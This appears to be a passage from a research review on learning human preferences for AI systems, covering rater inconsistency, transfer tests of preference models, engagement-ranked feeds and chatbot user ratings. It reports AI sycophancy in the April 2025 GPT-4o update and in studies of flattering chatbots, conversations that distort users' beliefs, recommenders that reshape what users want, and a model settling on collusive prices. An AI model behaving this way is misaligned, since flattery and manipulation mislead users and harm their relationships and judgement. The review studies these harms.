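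A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across all requests. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But suppose Ana scores five requests about privacy at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are much worse than others, while Ben scores all five at 90 because he disapproves of the subject. This measure can make Ana look less consistent than Ben, even if she thought harder about the requests and would give the same scores next week.

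People with below-average ratios also gave requests harm scores about 13 points higher. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are biased towards permissiveness. The result could also arise if the "consistent" half included many people like Ben, who give high scores to everything in a theme. In that case, removing people like Ana would remove careful judgements rather than noise.

To test the filter's effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers do not explain how they got 18.6% from these numbers. Removing half the raters at random would be a useful comparison, since this could also change the verdict on requests where opinion is evenly divided.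 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering raters this way leads to better reward models.

### A three-day retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures more directly how often people repeat a judgement about chatbot answers. It asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

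| First judgement | Comparisons repeated | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% |
| Total | 75 | 68.0% |

With ten people, the true rates could be quite different, but the direction makes sense because people should be more consistent when they feel more strongly. Because slight preferences were so unreliable, the researchers tested their reward model only on pairs where one answer was "much better", and it predicted 72.8% of those choices. The test left out more than half of the cases in which people preferred one answer, which an assistant in ordinary use would also have to handle.

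The researchers describe 72.8% as approaching the test-retest figure of 73.9%, but that figure is not necessarily the upper limit on a model's accuracy. If people have an 85% chance of giving their usual answer to each question, they will repeat themselves about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 85% of the time. If people are instead certain about just under half of the questions and guess on the rest, they will also repeat themselves 74% of the time, but no model can do better than 74%. Asking each person the same question several times would show which case is closer to the truth.

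### Whether averaging or a better noise model is enough

A defender of current methods can argue that none of this requires a new theory, because random errors average out as the number of raters grows, and developers can extend the Bradley-Terry rule by giving each rater and each question its own noise level. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that an answer with no information about a person's values should be treated differently from one that depends on how the question is worded.

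Both sides are partly right. Averaging is enough for requests like the one about the app, where the effects of wording cancel out. A noise level for each question would also help with the greeting, because the model could learn to give ratings of greetings little weight. Neither solves the problem with the reactor, where one wording consistently scores higher. A model could include the effect of wording only if the developer had collected ratings for several wordings, and even then it would not show which wording gives the right score.

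Another view is that inconsistency mainly reflects the quality of the rater. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes having people label some items twice and basing their pay on how often their two labels match, on the assumption that a committed rater will be highly consistent. This could discourage random clicking. But the kidney studies suggest that conscientious people also change their answers to hard questions, often after thinking for longer. The scheme would also pay the full amount to someone who always picks the longer chatbot answer, because their choices would be perfectly consistent.

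Repeated questions are more useful for diagnosing problems than for setting raters' pay. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks, but a mismatch on any of them can have an innocent explanation.

| What the developer repeats | What a mismatch may indicate | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same question at a later date | A non-attitude | A near tie, or a real change of mind |
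| The same question in different words | A constructed preference | The wordings mean different things to the rater |
| The same two options in the opposite order | Careless answering | A near tie |
| Other questions about the same value | No coherent view | The rater sees a difference that the developer missed |

The simplest version is cheap. In the researchers' example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The researchers suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary raters. A person who gives the same answer 80% of the time on average could easily do so on anywhere from 60% to 95% of 20 repeated items.

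None of the checks can detect when raters each apply a different standard consistently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check and still disagree about most answers. A developer would have to ask them how they interpreted the word.

### Which answer an AI system should follow

When a person's answers change, a developer can follow the earlier answer, the later one or a combination. Keswani and colleagues argue that the choice depends on why the person changed. In their study, people with stable answers gradually based their decisions on fewer features. They may have been learning what mattered most to them, which would make the later answers better, or they may have tired of the task and started using a shortcut, which would make the earlier answers better.

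Researchers could partly separate these explanations by looking at when answers change. Tiredness should build up during a session and wear off before the next, while a considered change should last. The change in this study continued across sessions on different days, which counts against ordinary tiredness but not against boredom with the whole study. Asking the same question a third or fourth time can show whether a change lasts, as in the long-run surveys of social attitudes. But shortcuts and habits can last too. People who rejected low offers to train an AI kept doing so after the training had ended, apparently out of habit.

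People's reasons therefore matter as well as their choices. Suppose Ruth favours the younger patient in her first two sessions and the one who has waited longer in the next three. If she explains that she had not considered how unfair it is to keep passing over people on the waiting list, the system should follow her later answers. If she is surprised to hear that she changed, her answers may have depended on which feature she happened to notice first. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone, even over several sessions, why a person changed, and recommend collecting explanations too.

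A developer could also show Ruth her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. This reflective answer is better evidence of what she wants than either original answer, because she gives it with more information. Just asking her to confirm each choice is unlikely to work, since people in the kidney study rarely used the chance to go back. But Ruth may also construct her reflective answer from whatever the developer emphasises. The developer should therefore repeat the exercise on another day, with the arguments in a different order, and check whether she reaches the same conclusion. If she has been using the AI system in the meantime, the developer should also consider whether the system changed her mind.

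Sometimes Ruth will not reach the same conclusion. If an assistant is only choosing between two wordings of an answer for her, it can then use either one with little harm. But a kidney exchange should not treat her latest choice, or a 53% majority, as a reason to always favour one kind of patient. It could record a tie and decide by a rule people have agreed on for other reasons, such as waiting time or a lottery.

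## Tests of whether learned preference models transfer to new situations

Even if Ruth always gave the same answers, an AI system acting for her would soon face choices nobody had asked her about, and it would have to rely on a model fitted to her past choices. Researchers can test such a model by fitting it in one situation and checking what it does in another. These tests provide evidence about people only if people made the choices, and in several of them, language models or simulated players made some or all of the choices.

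### Dividing dollars and medicine

In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) had an AI assistant learn how a group plays the ultimatum game by observing it. The players were copies of the language model GPT-4, each with an instruction such as "be selfish when making offers". After each set of games, one copy of GPT-4 read the record and wrote a policy for the assistant, and another copy played by that policy. The researchers ran 20 simulations in each setting.

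Selfish players offered nothing and altruistic players offered everything. The assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision of its policy. When 80% of the group was selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the simulations produced a selfish assistant and the rest an altruistic one. Together, the simulations reflected the mix of players in the group, but each assistant learned only one policy, so it would have misrepresented some of the players it had watched.

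The researchers then took assistants that had learned from selfish players dividing dollars and had them divide grams of medicine. Their offers were no longer reliably selfish and moved towards the assistant's starting policy, which the researchers had arbitrarily set to altruistic. Assistants trained on amounts below 1,000 showed similar changes when dividing billions.

This is a failure by the study's own standard, because the instruction to be selfish applied to any currency. The right answer is less obvious with real people, because someone who keeps every dollar of a windfall may still share medicine with a stranger who needs it. An assistant that applied the selfish policy to that person's medicine would be wrong. To find out whether people who are selfish with money are also selfish with medicine, researchers have to ask the same people to divide both.

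### From onions to donations

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) learned from people playing an online cooking game. They recruited 300 US residents, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play 60-second rounds. In the first round, each participant controlled a chef whose onions were close to the stove. The chef next to them had to walk further for onions. Participants could pass onions to the other chef, but this took time they could have spent making their own soup. They did not know that a computer controlled the other chef.

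In that round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so sharing varied much more within each group than between the two averages. Culture may not explain the whole gap, because about 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers report that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour.

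Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to train one model on the play of Latino participants and another on the play of White participants. On a scale where having the onions oneself is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the first model and 0.08 in the second. The researchers then tested the models in six kitchens with different layouts, and the first model assigned a higher value to sharing than the second in all six.

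The last test used a different task, in which an AI agent repeatedly chose whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers manually replaced "the other chef has an onion" with "the other agent has the resource" and kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The agent with the higher value donated more often.

No person played in the new kitchens or made the donation decisions. The results therefore show that a program that puts more value on another agent having something will give that agent more, which is nearly true by construction. Sharing onions also requires less sacrifice than donating. The onions never run out, so sharing one takes only a few seconds. In the donation task, the donor earns roughly 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so a gift brings it closer to having nothing. A person who shares onions freely might be much more careful in that position.

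Translating onions into money adds another assumption. The donation model records only whether each agent has any money left, so it treats an agent with one unit and an agent with ten as equally well off. Oliveira and colleagues propose having Latino and White participants make the donation decisions themselves, and say the AI would be culturally misaligned if the participants' choices did not match its predictions.

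### A rule that people voted for

Researchers can also ask people whether they like what a system has learned, as Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Participants began with unequal sums of money and decided how much to invest in a common pot. A rule then divided the proceeds among them. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes, using simulated players that imitated earlier human players. New groups of people played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they preferred.

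The AI's rule won a majority of the votes. It reduced the initial inequality and gave less to people who contributed little of what they had. The vote is better evidence than the onion study because real people judged the result. But they judged the rule in the same game the AI had designed it for, so the test covers new players but not a new situation. Some may also have voted for the rule because it earned them more, and a majority can favour a rule that the minority has good reason to reject.

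### Training a language model on a utility function

Chen, Hansen and Lu's *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes an experiment they ran with Amit Dhanda in 2025 to test transfer to situations much further from the original games. GPT-4o first played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games that other researchers had used to estimate people's social preferences. The researchers fitted a utility function to its choices, with weights on guilt and envy, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and a "Kantian" weight on acting as one would want everyone to act.

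| Weight | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (dislike of being ahead) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Envy (dislike of being behind) | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Kantian | Not distinguishable from 0 | 0.10 |

They then trained two new versions of the model on a few hundred examples each. One learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other also learned to value the Kantian principle. The examples came from formulas rather than people's choices, and the estimates for people served as a benchmark. The experiment therefore tests whether a language model can adopt a utility function and apply it elsewhere, not whether the function describes what people want.

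The Kantian version also behaved differently on tasks unrelated to dividing money. It scored 0.84 for resisting attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Its accuracy on part of a test of social bias rose from 0.72 to 0.97, but it made things up as often as the original model did. In simulated markets where two sellers repeatedly set prices, the self-interested version settled at the monopoly price when told not to undermine profits, while the Kantian version resisted stable collusion.

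Surprisingly, training on examples about money made a model better at refusing harmful requests. The model may have applied the Kantian principle more widely, or training on examples with written reasoning may have made it generally more careful. The self-interested version also learned from examples with written reasoning, so its score on the same safety tests would help distinguish these explanations.

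Only one of the new tasks, a set of dilemmas from the Moral Machine, compared the model with people. The Kantian version's answers were closer to human judgements than the original or self-interested versions' answers were. But the human judgements come from a website that did not let visitors choose equal treatment, so a closer match is not clearly an improvement.

### Predicting play in 883,320 games

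A model can fit one game for reasons that don't apply to other games. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) illustrates this with a dictator game in which people give between $6 and $9 out of $20. A language model could reproduce these gifts if a researcher told it either to pick a random number from 6 to 9 or to be self-interested but fair. Testing the predictions on held-out participants would not show which instruction was better, since both fit everyone who played that game. A $5 game would show this, because the first instruction would have the model give more than the $5 available.

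Manning and Horton used this approach on a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets another 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions that mostly described how many such steps a player thinks ahead. They had GPT-4o play the game under each instruction, then found the mixture of instructions that produced requests closest to those of 108 students.

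The researchers tested the mixture based on steps of reasoning on two variants of the game that other students had played, and compared it with instructions that had no basis in theory. Telling GPT-4o to play as various historical figures never worked well, even with fitted weights, 89% of which went to Julius Caesar. Instructions of the form "You always pick 17" matched the original game perfectly but predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o without instructions. Only the mixture based on steps of reasoning predicted all three games better than GPT-4o without instructions.

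For the main test, the researchers varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning it, which produced 883,320 different games. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 new people each play one. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without instructions did, 1.48 times as much as a standard psychological model of strategic thinking did, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to the other.

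These averages apply to the whole family of games and not only to the 1,500 that people played. For a game x, the researchers compare two models by

Λ(x) = E[log P₁(y|x) − log P₂(y|x)]

Here y is a person's choice, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two models gave it. Λ is positive if the first model predicts better. Manning and Horton prove that the average of Λ over the sampled games is an unbiased estimate of its average over the whole family, and that the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples. The proof requires three things:

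- The researchers fix the family in advance and draw games from it at random, with every game having some chance of selection.
- They assign people to games at random, and people choose independently.
- Both models give some probability to every choice that people might make, and the differences between their log probabilities don't vary without limit.

The games don't need to have anything in common, because a model doing well in some and badly in others only widens the confidence interval. The interval's width depends mainly on the number of games, so three players in each of 1,500 games are more useful than 1,500 players in each of three games.

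A researcher who picks one new situation by hand can easily pick one that suits the model, and most tests of transfer ignore this problem. Manning and Horton's framework and a very similar one by Isaiah Andrews and colleagues avoid it by sampling situations at random from a family of situations. The results apply only within that family. If the family contains every way of dividing money between two people, for example, the results do not apply to medicine.

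The guarantee also applies only to the average across games. A ratio of 1.54 could arise if the mixture gave people's choices twice as much probability as its rival in 80% of games and about half as much in the other 20%. An AI system that relied on the mixture's predictions would have no warning that it was in one of those other games. The guarantee compares two models, so the better one may still be too inaccurate to use. GPT-4o without instructions was easy to beat in Arad and Rubinstein's game, where it asked for 19 shekels 87% of the time, compared with 12% of the students.

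These games measure how far ahead people think more than what they value. But Manning and Horton also applied their approach to games about sharing money, fitting a language model's instructions to people's earlier choices. They report that the fitted model predicted new participants' choices substantially better than a model without instructions. This is one of the few tests in which researchers learned something like a social preference from real people and then checked it on other people in new games. However, the method predicts how choices are distributed across a population, so an assistant could not use it to learn how one person differs from everyone else.

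### Flexible models and noisier participants

The most direct studies of transfer between datasets of real choices use gambles. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues compared models that predict the guaranteed sum of money people consider as good as a given gamble. Flexible machine-learning methods were more accurate than standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of participants, but the economic models were more accurate when tested on a new domain.

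A likely reason is that a flexible method also learns whatever is peculiar to the people and gambles in its training data, while an economic model with two or three parameters cannot. Reward models are neural networks, which are very flexible, so they may have the same problem. But they learn from far more varied questions than a set of gambles, so the result may not apply to them.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared a large online dataset of choices between gambles with laboratory data. They found that neural networks learned biases specific to their training data. Online participants' choices were closer to 50/50, even when one gamble was clearly better, which the researchers attributed to noisier decisions. A network trained on laboratory choices predicted the online ones much better once the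 researchers added a model of this noise.

Without such a correction, a model can underestimate the strength of a preference. Suppose choices follow the logistic rule, people have the same preference online and in the laboratory, and one gamble is better by 2 on the laboratory's scale. Laboratory participants choose it 88% of the time. If online participants are twice as noisy, they choose it only 73% of the time, and a model trained on their choices will predict 73% for the laboratory too. The model still ranks the gambles correctly, which is enough for a system that only has to choose the better one. But a system that weighs this preference against one measured in the laboratory will give it too little weight.

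### Separating a value from its usual company

Sometimes a preference model fits all of a person's past choices by relying on a feature the person doesn't care about. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that learned to recommend family doctors could keep the patient away from doctors in other specialties who explain treatments just as well.

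The benchmark deliberately pairs one value with one surface feature throughout a series of choices by an invented user. A language model reads these choices and then has to predict what the user would choose when the pairings are swapped.

| | Option A | Option B | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, in formal language | Promotes justice, in informal language | Always A |
| Test | Avoids harm, in informal language | Promotes justice, in formal language | The model has to predict it |

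The logistic rule shows why the examples cannot settle the answer. Let a be how much more the user wants option A because of its value, and b how much more they want formal language. Then

P(A in the examples) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b)))

P(A in the test) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a user picks A in 95% of the examples, a + b is about 2.94. The probability that the user picks A in the test is then 95% if only the value matters to them, 5% if only the language matters, and 50% if both matter equally. All three cases produce the same 95% rate in the examples, so more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them.

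Ashkinaze and colleagues tested nine language models, using 11 values and 20 surface features. The models predicted the option with the user's value only 30% of the time overall, and individual models ranged from 23% to 40%. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the figure to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The newest of the nine dates from April 2025, so current models may behave differently.

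The researchers had people check their materials in three ways. Crowdworkers who gave a definite rating classified values and the selected surface features correctly about 90% of the time. Other participants learned which value a user preferred and predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. In the third check, participants knew which combinations of value and surface feature the two options represented, and they matched the options to those combinations correctly in 98% of 210 trials.

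These checks show that the options express the intended values, but nobody asked people to infer the value from examples, as the models had to. People might also score below 50% on this task. There is also no real user whose next choice could show which prediction was right. If someone had been choosing formal language all along, a model that based its prediction on the language would be correct. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values do not always guide choices, and that differences between models may be more informative than the scores.

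The result is therefore best understood as measuring what language models assume when the evidence is ambiguous. They tend to assume that the user cares about the surface feature. An assistant that learns from a handful of its user's choices could misread the user's preferences in this way, and it could avoid this by asking the user about one of the swapped pairs.

### Personas in three games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, also used language models, but inferred the preferences of the models themselves. They gave three models personas that specified what to care about, such as their own earnings, their partner's earnings, equality or the environment. Each model used these personas in three games, in which players contributed to a public good, contributed to avoid a possible shared loss,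 or drew on a resource that could run out. The models also completed 15 separate tests of social and environmental preferences, ten of them established and five designed for the study.

The researchers fitted a utility function together with a choice model that allowed for noise, short-sightedness, repeated actions and random lapses. They then used the whole fitted model to predict choices in the other games. It usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the assumption that the language model would follow its persona perfectly. Preferences inferred from the separate tests predicted behaviour in the games less consistently. Without a persona, the language models valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in the tests, but gave them almost no weight in the games.

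Even for personas meant to care only about the environment, the inferred environmental weight varied between games. It averaged 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the game with a possible loss, and 0.42 in the game with a shared resource. Holding back in the shared-resource game can also raise a player's own earnings, which may make it harder to distinguish environmental concern from self-interest.

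None of this is evidence about people, because language models made every choice. The researchers gave the model the same persona text in every game, so they supplied what was meant to carry over. Studies of transfer need to find out whether people have anything comparable. The gap between tests and games resembles the weak links between people's choices in different settings, but it could have a different cause. For example, a language model might recognise a famous test of generosity and give the answer that appeared most often in its training data.

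Simulated players are still useful for checking a method. Abels and colleagues told the players which preferences to have, so they could compare their estimates with those preferences. Researchers can never make this comparison with people, because they don't know people's true preferences. A method that cannot recover the preferences of simulated players is unlikely to do better with a real person, but success with simulated players does not show that it will work for real people.

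### Which changes researchers have tested on people

The tests on people cover a much narrower range of changes than the tests on programs.

| What changes | Tests with real people's choices in the new situation | Tests in which only programs acted |
|---|---|---|
| The participants | Votes by new groups on an AI's redistribution rule; gambles online and in the laboratory | |
| The rules of a game | A random sample from 883,320 strategic games; games about sharing money | New kitchen layouts; persona games |
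| What people divide | | Dollars to medicine |
| The kind of decision | | Onions to donations; money games to price-setting and safety tests |
| Which surface features accompany a value | | Deep Value Benchmark |

The study by Bruhin and colleagues also belongs in the second row, because the player types it identified helped predict the same people's behaviour in other games. Predicting individuals' behaviour is closer to what a personal assistant needs to do than forecasting a whole population's, though a type is still a coarse description of one person.

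In the studies with human participants, the models transferred reasonably well between similar games, but less well between groups that differed in how carefully they chose. A developer could use such a model to forecast how a population will play another money game. Using it to decide how to share medicine would require assuming that the model also applies there. These studies have tested that assumption only with copies of GPT-4, and the theory of misspecified choice models does not guarantee in general that it holds.

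None of these studies tested whether a model fitted to people's choices in an experiment could predict what they did in everyday life. Nor did any compare models trained on ordinary choices with models trained on choices people make when they know an AI is learning from them, even though that knowledge can change how people play. Almost all of the studies measured whether a model predicts behaviour. Only the redistribution study asked people to choose between the AI's solution and an alternative after experiencing both, which tests more directly whether a system has learned what they want.

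## User choices and later judgments in deployed systems

Deployed systems record far more choices than experiments do. Chatbot users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and social media users like, share, reply or keep scrolling. People make these choices in the setting researchers want to understand, so the data avoid many of the problems of laboratory games. But people make most of these choices within seconds, and they may judge an answer differently after acting on it.

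### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

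Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, though none of those required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

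By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Favourable user choices failed to predict whether the model was fit for general release. The case is weaker evidence that individuals changed their minds, because OpenAI published no ratings and did not report that the users who liked the update in testing later disliked it. Those who objected may have been different users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found both reactions in users' posts about ChatGPT. Some wrote that constant approval made its feedback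 meaningless or encouraged people to distance themselves from friends, while others credited it with improving someone's mental health. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

### Engagement and stated wishes on social media

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and time spent looking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Each user then rated both sets of posts in random order, without knowing which set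 each post came from.

Users wanted to see posts like those the algorithm chose only slightly more than posts like the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations). For political posts, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so a company that treats time as a measure of preference would have overestimated how much users liked the algorithm's choices.

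Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten posts each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's list, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This part of the study was exploratory and drew on only about 20 posts per person. Users also rated each post right after reading it, so their answers were quick judgments too, though more deliberate than a click.

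A person's broad values are a less immediate standard for judging a feed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how important they considered 19 values from Schwartz's theory. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The importance people gave to each value correlated at 0.30 on average with how often the accounts they followed expressed it, but at −0.15 with how strongly X's algorithm promoted it. The second correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

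Replies may explain part of this. The posts people liked or shared tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to did not, probably because people often reply to argue. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If an algorithm counts an angry reply as a sign that the person wants similar posts, it infers the wrong preference, and more replies will make the error worse. However, Epstein and colleagues recorded only 961 likes, shares and replies, of which about 65 were replies, and they have not tested this explanation experimentally.

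### A user with conflicting preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a platform that only wants to make its users happy can make this kind of mistake. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping it would be taken away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it might have been the right decision.

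In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. While it does, items are worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done instead. Once the reflective side has had enough, the user would like to leave, but with probability p each item appeals to the impulsive side, which automatically goes on to the next. The averages for a visit are

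items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the items the user then viewed on impulse. Suppose a platform can offer Ben either cooking lessons or short clips, with v = 3 and W = 1 for both.

| | q | p | Items Ben wanted | Items viewed on impulse | Total items | Net benefit |
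|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lessons | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Short clips | 0.8 | 6/7 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 4 |

Ben views more clips than lessons, so a platform that uses longer visits as a measure of satisfaction will offer him clips, though he benefits five times as much from the lessons. If the platform makes the clips harder to stop watching, his visits can lengthen to 15 items, at which point he gains nothing from them. Beyond that, he decides on reflection to stop visiting, so engagement rises steadily until he suddenly quits.

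Content that appeals to the impulsive side can still benefit the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes harder to stop watching. With such content, Ben's benefit can rise at first and fall only later. The platform cannot tell from the length of his visits whether his benefit is rising or falling.

The model treats the reflective side's preferences as what Ben really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot supply this kind of assumption. The assumption is easy to accept when the choice is about potato chips, but harder to accept for someone whose reflective side disapproves of all leisure.

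### Ratings and regret in conversations with chatbots

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked at the time. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which is a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments with the AI's, or lead to actions that do not reflect the user's values. A version of Claude classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller version screened out irrelevant ones.

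About 1,100 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort users' beliefs. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of the users who appeared to have acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

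Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted, or judged something, against their own values | Well below average |

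The low ratings in the last row are unsurprising, because the researchers often identified these cases from users' expressions of regret. The middle row is more informative, because most people who had adopted a distorted belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, still held it and did not regret the conversation. Developers can use ratings to find harm that users have noticed, but relying on them may reward harmful responses when users don't notice the harm.

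Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and had the reward model choose the best. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it. The reward model therefore did not strongly favour disempowering answers, as users' ratings might suggest it would, but it did not select against them either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

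The link between disempowerment potential and high ratings could exist because people who seek approval from a chatbot also rate it generously. Experiments can rule this out by assigning flattering answers at random. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how such answers affect people in conflict with someone. The table shows the effects of flattery in live conversations, measured in points on the study's rating scales, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

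| Participant's judgment | Effect of flattery (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.38 (0.20 to 0.56) |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.51 (0.26 to 0.76) |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.06 (0.81 to 1.30) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.51 (−0.78 to −0.25) |

People given flattering answers about a conflict rated the answers more highly and became less willing to make up with the other person. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should have been in the right about equally often, so at least one group misjudged its conflicts on average. But these results are intentions and opinions recorded during the study, so they don't show whether anyone later regretted the advice.

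Longer experiments can measure effects beyond the first impression. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The study concludes that flattering AI makes contact with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. If so, users could rate each conversation highly even as harm builds up across many of them.

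### Systems that change what people want

A system that learns from people's choices can also influence those choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If his recommendation system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose the original Bob values each conspiracy video at −100 and a day without one at 0, while the influenced Bob values each video at +100.

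Over ten days, a system that always shows him a video scores −100 on the first day and +100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. A system that leaves him alone scores 0. A system trained to maximise the ratings Bob gives at the time will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though Bob as he was at the start would rate the same ten days at −1,000 in total.

The developer could instead learn Bob's preferences once, at the start, and keep using them. This protects his original preferences, but if he already believes in conspiracies at that point, the system will keep him believing in them even if he would have lost interest on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

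We can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is good or bad. They would be the same if Bob hated his first piano lesson and loved the next nine, in which case most people would be glad someone had pushed him to start. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system whose user's preferences can change. Each one either permits undesirable influence or requires so much caution that the system should often do nothing.

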